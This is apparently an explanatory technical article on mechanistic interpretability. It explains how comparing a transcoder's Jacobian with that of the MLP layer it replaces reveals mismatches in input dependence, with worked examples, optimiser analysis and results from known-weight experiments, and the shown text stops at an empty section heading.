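# Comparing a transcoder's input dependence with the Jacobian of the MLP it replaces

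## Transcoders, Jacobians and the question of what an MLP reads

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active layer trained to predict the output of a language model's MLP layer from that layer's input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, study the transcoder in place of the MLP layer because the MLP layer is harder to analyse. This works only if the two layers compute the same thing in the same way.

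The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, can be used to test whether a transcoder computes its output in the same way as the MLP it replaces. Two layers can give the same output on every text anyone has run through them and still depend on different parts of the input, in which case their derivatives differ.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

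A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token, and each later layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In the common arrangement, where each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, the vector arriving at the MLP in block $\ell$ is

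$$x = e + \sum_{k \le \ell} \text{attn}_k + \sum_{k < \ell} \text{mlp}_k$$

where $e$ is the embedding and the other terms are what each attention and MLP layer added at this token. Attention layers carry information from one token to another; an MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately.

The stream is a sum, and a later layer reads it by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, so we can ask how much of what the layer reads came from each term. However, different sources have to write along overlapping directions, because there are far more neurons than dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues count about a hundred upstream neurons per dimension by the middle of a 50-layer model.

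Before the MLP reads the stream, the model normalises it by dividing the vector by a measure of its overall size (some models subtract the mean first) and rescaling each coordinate by a learned weight. This step is linear except for the division, because the divisor varies from token to token, so one can fold the rest into the weights that follow.

The MLP itself, in its simplest form, is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

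Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ might be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Many recent models use gated MLPs, where each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input, one of them passed through $\sigma$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies gated models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In both gated and ungated MLPs, the output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron.

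Many neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. This makes a neuron-by-neuron description of the MLP long and hard to read, even though neurons look like the natural units for explaining it.

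### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same overall shape as a simple MLP, with far more hidden units and far fewer of them active at once:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each hidden unit is a feature. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder direction, the direction in the input that it reads. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, which it writes into the output in proportion to its activation $z_i$. To train the transcoder, researchers run text through the original model, record the MLP's input $x$ and output $y$ at each token, and minimise

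$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared output error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of active features but makes the prediction worse. The average number of features active on a token is called L0.

Transcoder variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. A TopK transcoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and zeroes the rest, and a JumpReLU transcoder zeroes every activation below a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues use a sparsity penalty that applies a tanh to the activations, so a very strong activation is penalized hardly more than a moderate one. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders on the layer 22 MLP of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. That MLP has 10,240 neurons, while the transcoders had between 32,000 and about a million features, with 64 active per token.

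The transcoder grew out of the sparse autoencoder, a layer of the same shape that reconstructs its own input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed predicting activations at a later point in the network instead, and one of its three versions predicted the MLP's output from the residual stream before the MLP. The features looked interpretable, but it was not yet clear whether they were better or worse than an autoencoder's. The researchers did expect transcoders to make it much easier to analyse circuits, the parts of a model that combine to produce a behaviour. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the method in full that June in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

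Transcoders caught on because autoencoders make it hard to trace circuits through an MLP. An autoencoder feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing an effect from a feature before the MLP to a feature after it means going through all of those neurons. The resulting circuit is either too large to handle or fails to separate what holds on one input from what holds in general.

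With transcoders the bookkeeping is short. Suppose feature $i$ in an early layer has activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder direction $u_j$. Feature $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, it therefore adds

$$z_i \,(u_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the quantity that feature $j$ passes through its ReLU. If $z_i = 3$ and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ has contributed 1.5. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the first factor depends on the input while the second comes from the weights alone. For an autoencoder at the same site, the path runs through the MLP's own nonlinearity and both factors change with the input.

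The link is simple because the transcoder has replaced the MLP. It is a property of the transcoder's weights, and it describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder's encoder directions match what the MLP responds to.

### What the Jacobian records

Take a layer with two inputs and a single neuron:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(2a - b)$$

At $a = 3$, $b = 1$ the output is 5. Raising $a$ by 0.1 gives 5.2, and raising $b$ by 0.1 gives 4.9, so the derivatives are 2 and −1 and the Jacobian is $(2, -1)$. At $a = 1$, $b = 4$ the sum inside the ReLU is −2, so the neuron is off. Small changes to either input don't change the output, and the Jacobian is $(0, 0)$. (The derivative does not exist exactly on the boundary, where $2a = b$.) A nonlinear layer's Jacobian therefore depends on the input and generally differs from token to token.

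For a layer with many inputs and outputs, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ says how fast output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Multiplying $J$ by a small change $v$ in the input gives approximately the resulting change in the output. If $Jv$ is close to zero, then $v$ is an ignored direction, meaning that a small move along it barely changes the output. An ignored direction can be a combination of inputs. The neuron above depends on both $a$ and $b$ while it is on, but raising $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.2 together leaves $y$ unchanged, because $2 \times 0.1 - 0.2 = 0$.

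The weights of an MLP and its transcoder are hard to compare directly because the two layers have different numbers of hidden units, with no obvious way to match them up. Even within one layer, the weights are partly arbitrary. As Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights, doesn't change what the layer computes. These changes don't affect the Jacobian either. The Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder also have the same shape, with one row per output coordinate and one column per input coordinate, regardless of the number of hidden units.

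*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the mechanistic faithfulness of a replacement layer as how closely its responses to changes in its input match the original MLP's. Comparing Jacobians measures this in the limit of infinitesimally small changes.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A replacement model is a model with every MLP layer replaced by a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues built theirs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of later MLP layers as well as their own. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers use a local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes building one by adding the difference between each MLP's true output and the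 transcoder's prediction as an error term, then fixing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. The local replacement model's outputs match the original model's exactly, but only on that prompt.

An attribution graph represents this local model. Its nodes are the active features, token embeddings, error terms and candidate output tokens, and each edge has a weight that measures how much one node directly contributed to another. The contributions to a feature add up to the input to its activation function, so a researcher can read the graph as an account of why the feature fired.

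Every edge into a feature depends on that feature's encoder direction. If the encoder reads the wrong thing, those edges are wrong. The error terms don't fix this, because they correct the layer's output without changing its encoders.

### What the training loss leaves open

The loss compares outputs, on training inputs, and charges for activations. It has no term for which parts of $x$ produced the prediction. A small constructed example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose an MLP computes

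$$y_1 = \text{ReLU}(a), \qquad y_2 = \text{ReLU}(b)$$

where one earlier layer supplies $a$ and another supplies $b$. Suppose also that $a$ and $b$ happen to be equal throughout the training text. A transcoder with the inputs swapped, computing $\hat{y}_1 = \text{ReLU}(b)$ and $\hat{y}_2 = \text{ReLU}(a)$, then has zero error and pays exactly the same sparsity penalty as a correct one. When both units are on, the Jacobians are

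$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and they have no nonzero entry in common.

Olah thinks researchers, Olah included, underestimated this problem when they took up transcoders in 2024. An autoencoder describes what a vector contains. The description may be clumsy, but it won't mislead anyone about the contents as long as its features are interpretable and account for the vector. A transcoder is a claim about how one vector produces another, and that claim can be false even when every prediction on the training data is good. Ameisen and colleagues had listed the same limitation, writing that when a transcoder reconstructs outputs accurately, there is "no guarantee that it does so via the same mechanisms". Lange and colleagues (2026) remark in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn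 Unfaithful Circuits* that circuits drawn from transcoders are, strictly speaking, circuits of the replacement model, and researchers assume that they describe the original.

A transcoder for a single layer has to match the MLP's output after only one nonlinear step, so it has much less freedom than a substitute for the whole network would have. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Two of them can return the same sorted list by different routes, but if their memory also had to match after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. The single-layer constraint limits how much the transcoder's computation can differ from the MLP's without ruling out differences, and measurements suggest that plenty remain. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski report a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, where 1 means the same up to a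 positive scale factor and 0 means no overall agreement. However, some of the shortfall from 1 is unavoidable for a layer with few active features.

A mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's can involve two faults. One is that the transcoder's output changes with some part of the input that doesn't affect the MLP's output. The other is misattribution, which means assigning an upstream source an effect on the MLP's output that it did not have, or missing one that it did have.

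Either fault can occur alone. In the swapped example, the MLP has no ignored directions while both units are on, yet the transcoder credits each output to the wrong earlier layer. The reverse can happen if we return to $y = \text{ReLU}(2a - b)$ and add a third input $c$ that the MLP ignores. If $c$ is zero throughout the training text, a transcoder computing $\text{ReLU}(2a - b + c)$ makes no errors on that text. Its attributions there are also correct, since a source that writes nothing along $c$ gets no credit through $c$. The fault appears only when $c$ changes, either on an unusual prompt or because a researcher shifts the stream in that direction as an experiment. The transcoder's output then changes while the MLP's stays the same.

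The faults can also occur together. If $c$ equals $a$ throughout the training text, a transcoder computing $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c)$ is again perfect on that text, but it attributes half of $a$'s effect to whichever layer wrote $c$. The attribution graph is then wrong on the same prompts where the prediction is exact.

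## Why a transcoder can predict an MLP's output from the wrong inputs

Two inputs don't have to match exactly for a transcoder to confuse them. Take an MLP with a single neuron,

$$y = \text{ReLU}(w)$$

where an attention layer wrote $w$ into the residual stream. Another coordinate of the stream, $u$, has been there since the embedding, and the attention layer mostly copies it, so that $w = u + n$. Let $u$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $n$ be independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.01. Now suppose a transcoder feature reads $u$ instead of $w$ and predicts $\text{ReLU}(u)$.

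When $u$ and $w$ are both positive, the prediction misses by exactly $n$, and when both are negative it doesn't miss at all. The mean squared error is therefore about half of 0.01, or 0.005. The variance of $y$ is 0.344, so the feature leaves only about 1.4% of the output variance unexplained. (This is a direct calculation, as are the other figures for this example.)

With the inputs in the order $(u, w)$, the MLP's Jacobian is $(0, 1)$ and the transcoder's is $(1, 0)$ whenever both units are on, so their cosine similarity is 0. An attribution graph would show the whole effect coming from the embedding and none from the attention layer. But if a researcher removed the attention layer's output, setting $w$ to zero, the MLP's output would drop to zero and the transcoder's would not change.

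A feature can also read a mixture of the two:

| Weight on $u$ | Weight on $w$ | Output variance unexplained | Cosine with the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we remove the noise, so that $w = u$ on every token, every entry in the third column becomes zero and the fourth column doesn't change. Any weights that sum to 1 then fit perfectly. For example, $\text{ReLU}(3u - 2w)$ makes no errors, even though its cosine with the MLP's Jacobian is −0.55.

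The general rule is easiest to see without the ReLU. Suppose the true layer computes $a \cdot x$, the fitted layer computes $a' \cdot x$, and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ records how much the inputs vary in each direction. Then

$$\text{output error} = (a' - a)^\top \Sigma\, (a' - a), \qquad \text{Jacobian error} = \lVert a' - a \rVert^2$$

The output error weights the derivative error in each direction by how much the data vary in that direction, while the Jacobian error weights all directions equally. In the example, $a' - a = (1, -1)$, so the Jacobian error is 2, but the output error is only 0.01 because $u - w$ hardly varies. In directions where the data don't vary at all, matching the outputs doesn't constrain the derivative.

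### What decides between the fits

With noise and no other pressure, the loss favours the true direction, as the table shows, so the feature should end up reading $w$ given enough data and training. However, the loss changes very little between the true direction and the wrong one. In the example, $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues of about 2 and 0.005, and gradient descent corrects errors at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. It therefore corrects the sum of the two weights about 400 times faster than their difference. As a result, the transcoder can predict the output well long before training settles which source the feature reads.

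Sparsity pressure can favor a transcoder that reads the wrong inputs. This can happen in the earlier MLP with outputs $\text{ReLU}(a)$ and $\text{ReLU}(b)$ if $a$ and $b$ are as closely matched as $u$ and $w$ were. A transcoder that computes each output from the correct input needs two active features whenever $a$ and $b$ are both positive. A single feature that reads $(a+b)/2$ and writes to both outputs halves the number of active features and loses only about 0.4% of the variance of each output. However, it attributes half of $\text{ReLU}(a)$ to $b$ and half of $\text{ReLU}(b)$ to $a$.

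Experiments on sparse autoencoders show this kind of merging. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses a toy model with five known features, with an average of two active at a time. When the autoencoder was limited to 1.8 active features, its learned directions for four of the features included a component of the fifth if the fifth was correlated with them. This component grew with the strength of the correlation, was negative when the correlation was negative, and was absent when there was no correlation. Sparsity can also combine with repetition in the data. Olah's toy transcoder learned a feature for a repeated data point that the original layer did not treat specially.

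Having too few features can also cause merging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder with fewer features than the data contain merges correlated features, and that the merging gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower. They attribute the merging to the reconstruction loss, so relaxing the sparsity penalty would not remove it. They think both conditions, too little width and correlated features, almost certainly hold for autoencoders trained on language models.

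These results come from autoencoders, whose input and target are the same vector, so applying them to transcoders is an inference. But a transcoder has the same kind of loss and the same limits on width and activity. A merged encoder direction also does more harm in a transcoder, because researchers use that direction to assign credit to upstream layers.

### What the optimiser leaves in place

When the data fit several encoders equally well, the outcome depends on where training started and which optimiser ran it. Feature $j$ computes $p = u_j \cdot x + b_j$ before its ReLU, so the gradient of the loss for one token is

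$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_j} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p}\, x$$

This gradient is a scalar multiple of the input, so plain gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to the encoder. If a direction $v$ is orthogonal to every training input, no step changes $v \cdot u_j$, which keeps its random initial value however long training runs. Momentum doesn't change this, because it only adds up past gradients.

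In the noiseless example, all inputs lie along $(1, 1)$, so gradient descent changes the sum of the two encoder weights but not their difference. If the encoder starts at $(0.5, -0.3)$ and the decoder weight is held at 1, training raises both encoder weights by 0.4 and stops at $(0.9, 0.1)$. The transcoder then fits the MLP's output perfectly, but the cosine between its encoder weights and the MLP's Jacobian is 0.11.

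The observation is an old one. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, made it for least-squares problems, and Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, described a "frozen subspace" of weights in which gradient descent does no learning. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out how much sensitivity this leaves behind. They studied a classifier with $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, trained on data that miss $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions. With standard initial weights, and with $k$ neurons active, the part of the gradient pointing out of the data is, with high probability, at least

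$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the neurons are active and the data span only half the dimensions, this is 0.35. The proof covers only first-layer training, but in their experiments the effect also appeared when they trained every layer.

A language model's residual stream probably has some variation in every dimension once one has collected hundreds of millions of tokens. A single feature sees far less of it, because a token on which the feature is off contributes nothing to its encoder's gradient. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their TopK transcoders for 15,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, about 490 million tokens in all. A feature that fired once per million tokens would have received about 490 gradients in a stream of 2,560 dimensions. Under plain gradient descent, at least 2,000 dimensions of its encoder would still hold random numbers. (Many features in those transcoders did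 stay close to their initial weights.)

Few people train transcoders with plain gradient descent, though. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the update no longer points along the input. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and proves that a linear layer trained from zero on one input $x$ ends up with weights proportional to $\text{sign}(x)$. Take $x = (3, 1)$ with a target of 1. Gradient descent reaches the weights $(0.3, 0.1)$, and the output does not change when the input moves along $(1, -3)$, a direction orthogonal to the only training input. Sign descent reaches $(0.25, 0.25)$, which fits equally well, but the output changes by −0.5 when $(1, -3)$ is added to the input. Sign descent can therefore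 create a dependence on an unused direction, not just preserve one that was there at the start. Wilson and colleagues had already proved that Adam itself can do the same in least-squares problems that a vector of equal-sized weights can solve.

Muon, a newer optimiser, gives all the directions present in the gradient matrix nearly equal step sizes. In the setting that Qu and colleagues analyse, the weights it trains end up along $x$, as they do with gradient descent. In a full encoder matrix, each row of a Muon update is a combination of the rows of the gradient matrix, so the weights still don't change along any direction orthogonal to all the training inputs. But a feature's update can include gradients from other features, so its encoder row can move along inputs on which the feature never fired. Shabalin and Piotrowski used Dion, which also orthonormalises its updates, for their TopK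 transcoders.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, and in a frozen direction nothing opposes the shrinking. Melamed and colleagues show that over $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the leftover part is multiplied by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$. Ordinary settings may remove little of it. With a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a decay of 0.1 and 12,000 steps, 79% remains. Starting from smaller weights also helps, since the leftover is proportional to them. Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK encoders start with rows of length 0.58, while the default in their JumpReLU code is about 0.1.

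Neither remedy recovers the true direction when two sources carry the same signal. Weight decay favours the smallest weights that fit the data. In the noiseless example those are $(0.5, 0.5)$, which have a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. However, if the MLP ignores an input that is always zero in training, weight decay correctly favours giving that input zero weight.

### Directions the MLP ignores

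To tell whether a transcoder depends on something the MLP ignores, we need to know which input directions the MLP ignores. Usually, no direction $v$ satisfies $W_{\text{in}}v = 0$, the condition for having no effect on any neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, $W_{\text{in}}$ has four times as many rows as columns, and such a matrix almost always responds to every direction, if only weakly. On a single token, however, the MLP may be insensitive to many directions. If an ungated ReLU MLP of that size had 1,000 active neurons, at least 1,560 independent directions out of 2,560 would have no first-order effect on its output at that token. With smooth activation functions such as Gemma's, these effects would be small rather than exactly zero.

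Normalisation adds a direction that the MLP nearly ignores on every token. RMSNorm, the usual form in recent models, computes

$$N(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{d} + \epsilon}$$

where $g$ holds the learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Differentiating gives

$$J_N = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{diag}(g)\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right)$$

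Now apply this to $x$ itself, which amounts to asking what happens when the stream vector gets longer without turning. Since $d\,r^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + d\epsilon$,

$$J_N\,x = \frac{\epsilon}{r^2}\,N(x)$$

With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $r$ around 1, the response is a millionth of $N(x)$. The MLP therefore receives almost no information about the length of the residual vector. In models that subtract the mean before dividing, adding the same amount to every coordinate of that vector doesn't change the MLP's input.

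A transcoder that reads the stream before normalisation has no such protection. Its Jacobian is the sum of $d_i u_i^\top$ over the active features, so

$$J_{\text{TC}}\,x = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,(u_i \cdot x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,(z_i - b_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the encoder bias. If the biases are small, this is the transcoder's whole output apart from its constant term. Make the stream 1% longer and the transcoder's output grows by about 1%, while the MLP's stays the same.

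The direction of $x$ is only one out of thousands, but it matters a lot for attribution. Because $x$ is a sum of upstream outputs, $J\,x$ is the sum of their first-order effects. These effects cancel almost exactly in the MLP but add up to the output in the transcoder. Training corrects this mismatch only to the extent that the data contain residual streams of different lengths pointing in similar directions.

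Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, that take their input after attention but before the normalisation. A transcoder that takes the normalised vector instead is, like the MLP, nearly insensitive to the length of the stream vector, because changes in the stream reach both layers through the same $N(x)$.

### Tests against known weights

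Nobody knows the right encoder directions for an ordinary transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoided this problem by training gated MLPs (the students) to copy another gated MLP (the teacher), the layer 17 MLP of Gemma 3 4B. They trained the students only to match the teacher's output, on about 330 million tokens, with no sparsity penalty. The widest student had as many neurons as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible.

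The student left 2.3% of the output variance unexplained, more than the misdirected feature did in the two-source example. A teacher neuron counted as recovered if some student neuron had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it in both the encoder and the decoder. A gated neuron has two input vectors, so the encoder comparison used their sum or difference, which approximates the input direction the neuron responds to when it fires strongly. The student recovered 72.6% of the neurons at this threshold and 52.2% at a threshold of 0.9. Many neurons had a perfectly aligned decoder but a noticeably less aligned encoder.

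The covariance formula suggests that this happens because an error in a decoder direction directly changes the output, whereas an error in an encoder direction changes it little if the inputs hardly vary along that error. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Training may have stopped too early, and the approximation used for gated encoders would lower their scores somewhat. But neither sparsity pressure nor lack of width can explain the gap in the widest student, which had enough neurons and active units.

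Narrower students still predicted fairly well despite recovering far fewer neurons. The share of neurons recovered was 28.2% at half the width, 6.3% at a quarter and 0.9% at an eighth, yet the narrowest student explained about 85% of the output variance. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined one teacher neuron that the quarter-width student had failed to copy, which fires on an opening bracket before an aside. The student had a neuron for brackets before citations, but it pushed the output the wrong way. A student neuron for em-dashes could produce the right effect by itself, so the student got the output right by responding to a different input. Of the 100 tokens on which the em-dash neuron fired most strongly, 87 were tokens where the teacher's bracket neuron was among the layer's 32 most active.

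Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead built a language model whose MLPs have the form of a TopK transcoder. It has five layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 8,192 neurons per MLP, of which exactly eight can contribute on any token. They trained the model on simple children's stories, then trained a transcoder of the same size and sparsity on the middle layer, along with an autoencoder on that layer's output. For each neuron in the original MLP, they took the highest cosine similarity with any learned feature, and averaged over neurons. The read columns below give this average for encoder directions and the neurons' input weights, and the write columns give it for decoder directions and the neurons' output weights.

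| Sparsity rule | Transcoder's output error | Transcoder, read | Transcoder, write | Autoencoder, write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.9% | 0.564 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 2.4% | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.7% | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 1.0% | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 3.6% | 0.422 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka are alternative ways of training sparse layers. The transcoder beats the autoencoder in every row, by 53% in the main setting, even though the autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce as input. This is good evidence for using transcoders to find what a layer writes. It doesn't show which method better finds what the layer reads, because Korznikov and colleagues also scored the autoencoder's encoder (0.410 in the main setting) against the write directions.

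Attribution depends on the read column, which is lower than the write column in every row. In the main setting, the transcoder could have matched the MLP exactly, and its output error was below 1%, but a read cosine of 0.564 means that the typical true read direction is about 56 degrees from the nearest learned one. Random directions would score roughly 0.24 by direct calculation, so the transcoder learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues argue that having to reproduce the MLP's behaviour keeps a transcoder from learning convenient but unfaithful features, but these figures look too low to support that claim. The average counts every neuron equally, including ones that almost never fire and that no method could recover from the data, so the match may be better on the neurons that contribute most to the MLP's output.

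The same testbed also gives direct evidence that a narrow layer merges read directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons (the student) to imitate the sparse MLP with 8,192 (the teacher), reaching an output error of 7.8%. A typical student neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons, and teacher neurons that often fired together tended to share student neurons. Each student neuron's input weights resembled a weighted average of the input weights of its teacher neurons. The cosine between the two was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

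## Computing the two Jacobians on the same input

Anyone with a model's weights can compute the MLP's Jacobian exactly on any token and compare it with the transcoder's, without knowing the correct encoder directions in advance. Both layers must receive the same input, taken from a run of the original model. In a replacement model, errors from earlier transcoders shift the input to later layers, and even a perfect transcoder would have a different Jacobian at that input from the one the MLP had in the original run.

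### Where to measure

Let $h$ be the residual stream after the attention layer. The MLP part of the block computes

$$x = g \odot \frac{h}{\rho}, \qquad m = \text{MLP}(x), \qquad y = g' \odot \frac{m}{\rho'}$$

where $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the root-mean-square sizes of $h$ and $m$, and $g$ and $g'$ are learned gains. The block then adds $y$ to the stream. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have the second normalisation, while Llama and Qwen models don't, so for them $y = m$.

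A transcoder's training determines which of these vectors it takes as input and which it predicts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. These transcoders all take the stream just after the first normalisation as input. According to the model card for *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, an older set for Gemma 2, Google folded the gain $g$ into the MLP's input weights before training, so those transcoders take $h/\rho$ as input instead of $x$. The card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* describes the input of its cross-layer transcoders as the stream just before each MLP layer, which could mean before or after the normalisation. When the documentation is ambiguous, one can feed the transcoder each candidate vector and keep the one that gives a low output error.

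The input variable for the derivatives is a separate choice. Writing $J$ for the MLP's Jacobian with respect to $x$, and $d$ for the width of the stream, the options are:

| Differentiate with respect to | MLP's Jacobian | What the comparison can't show |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $J$ | How much the gain amplifies each coordinate of the stream; any dependence on the stream's length |
| $h$, with $\rho$ frozen | $\frac{1}{\rho} J\,\text{diag}(g)$ | Any dependence on the stream's length |
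| $h$, with $\rho$ free | $\frac{1}{\rho} J\,\text{diag}(g)\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{d\rho^2}\right)$ | Errors in attribution-graph edges along $h$, since those edges use a frozen $\rho$ |

A transcoder that takes $x$ as input has the same right-hand factor as the MLP, while one that takes $h$ directly has no factor in the last two rows.

The gain can change the score a lot. Suppose a layer has one output, the MLP's Jacobian is $(1, 1)$ and the transcoder's is $(1, 0)$, both with respect to $x$. Their cosine is 0.71. With gains of $(1, 3)$, the Jacobians with respect to the stream are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the cosine drops to 0.32. With gains of $(3, 1)$ it rises to 0.95. (These are direct calculations, as are the other small examples and the operation counts in this section.)

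If the transcoder will be used in an attribution graph, the frozen version with the gain included is the natural choice, because upstream layers write to $h$ and Ameisen and colleagues freeze the denominators when they compute edges. The scalar $1/\rho$ then cancels in the cosine as long as the transcoder and the MLP both read the normalised vector. Freezing is a poor choice for a transcoder that reads $h$ directly, because it hides the transcoder's false dependence on the length of $h$. The previous section showed that the real MLP barely responds when $h$ gets longer, but freezing the denominator makes it appear to respond.

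Gemma also normalises the MLP's output $m$ to give $y$, so we have to choose where to compare outputs too. We can either carry the MLP's Jacobian $J$ through the normalisation to $y$, or undo the normalisation's gain in the transcoder's decoders and compare at $m$. The second option leaves a small bias. The normalisation removes any change in $m$ that only makes $m$ longer, so a perfect transcoder for $y$ doesn't reproduce that part of $J$. If that part holds a tenth of the squared size of $J$, a perfect transcoder scores $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$ instead of 1.

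### The MLP's Jacobian

For a plain MLP, a small change $v$ in the input changes the neurons' pre-activations by $W_{\text{in}}v$. Each neuron multiplies its change by the slope of its activation function, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the result to the output. So

$$J = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

With ReLU, only the active neurons contribute, each adding the outer product of its output weights and its input weights.

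A gated MLP computes two numbers for each neuron, $p = W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $q = W_{\text{up}}x$, and outputs

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(p) \odot q\big)$$

By the product rule, a change $v$ alters the neurons' activations by $\sigma'(p) \odot q \odot (W_{\text{gate}}v) + \sigma(p) \odot (W_{\text{up}}v)$. Collecting terms gives the formula that Shabalin and Piotrowski use:

$$J = W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{diag}(s_1)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \text{diag}(s_2)\,W_{\text{up}}\big], \qquad s_1 = \sigma'(p) \odot q, \qquad s_2 = \sigma(p)$$

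The vector $s_1$ holds each neuron's sensitivity to its gate, and $s_2$ holds its sensitivity to the number being gated. The function $\sigma$ is smooth (a form of GELU in Gemma and SiLU in Llama and Qwen), so neurons with a negative gate still contribute a little.

A gated neuron's read direction changes with its input. For a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a)\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are its gate and up pre-activations, the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $(3, 2)$ at $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $(-3, 2)$ at $a = 2$, $b = -3$. The read direction moves within the plane spanned by the neuron's gate and up weights, while a transcoder feature has the same encoder direction on every token. Suppose the two weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and $a$ and $b$ are both positive. A feature that reads the sum of the two vectors then has a cosine of 1 with the neuron's derivative when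 $a = b$, but 0.89 when $b = 3a$. Even a well-trained feature therefore can't match a gated neuron's derivative exactly on all tokens.

### The transcoder's Jacobian

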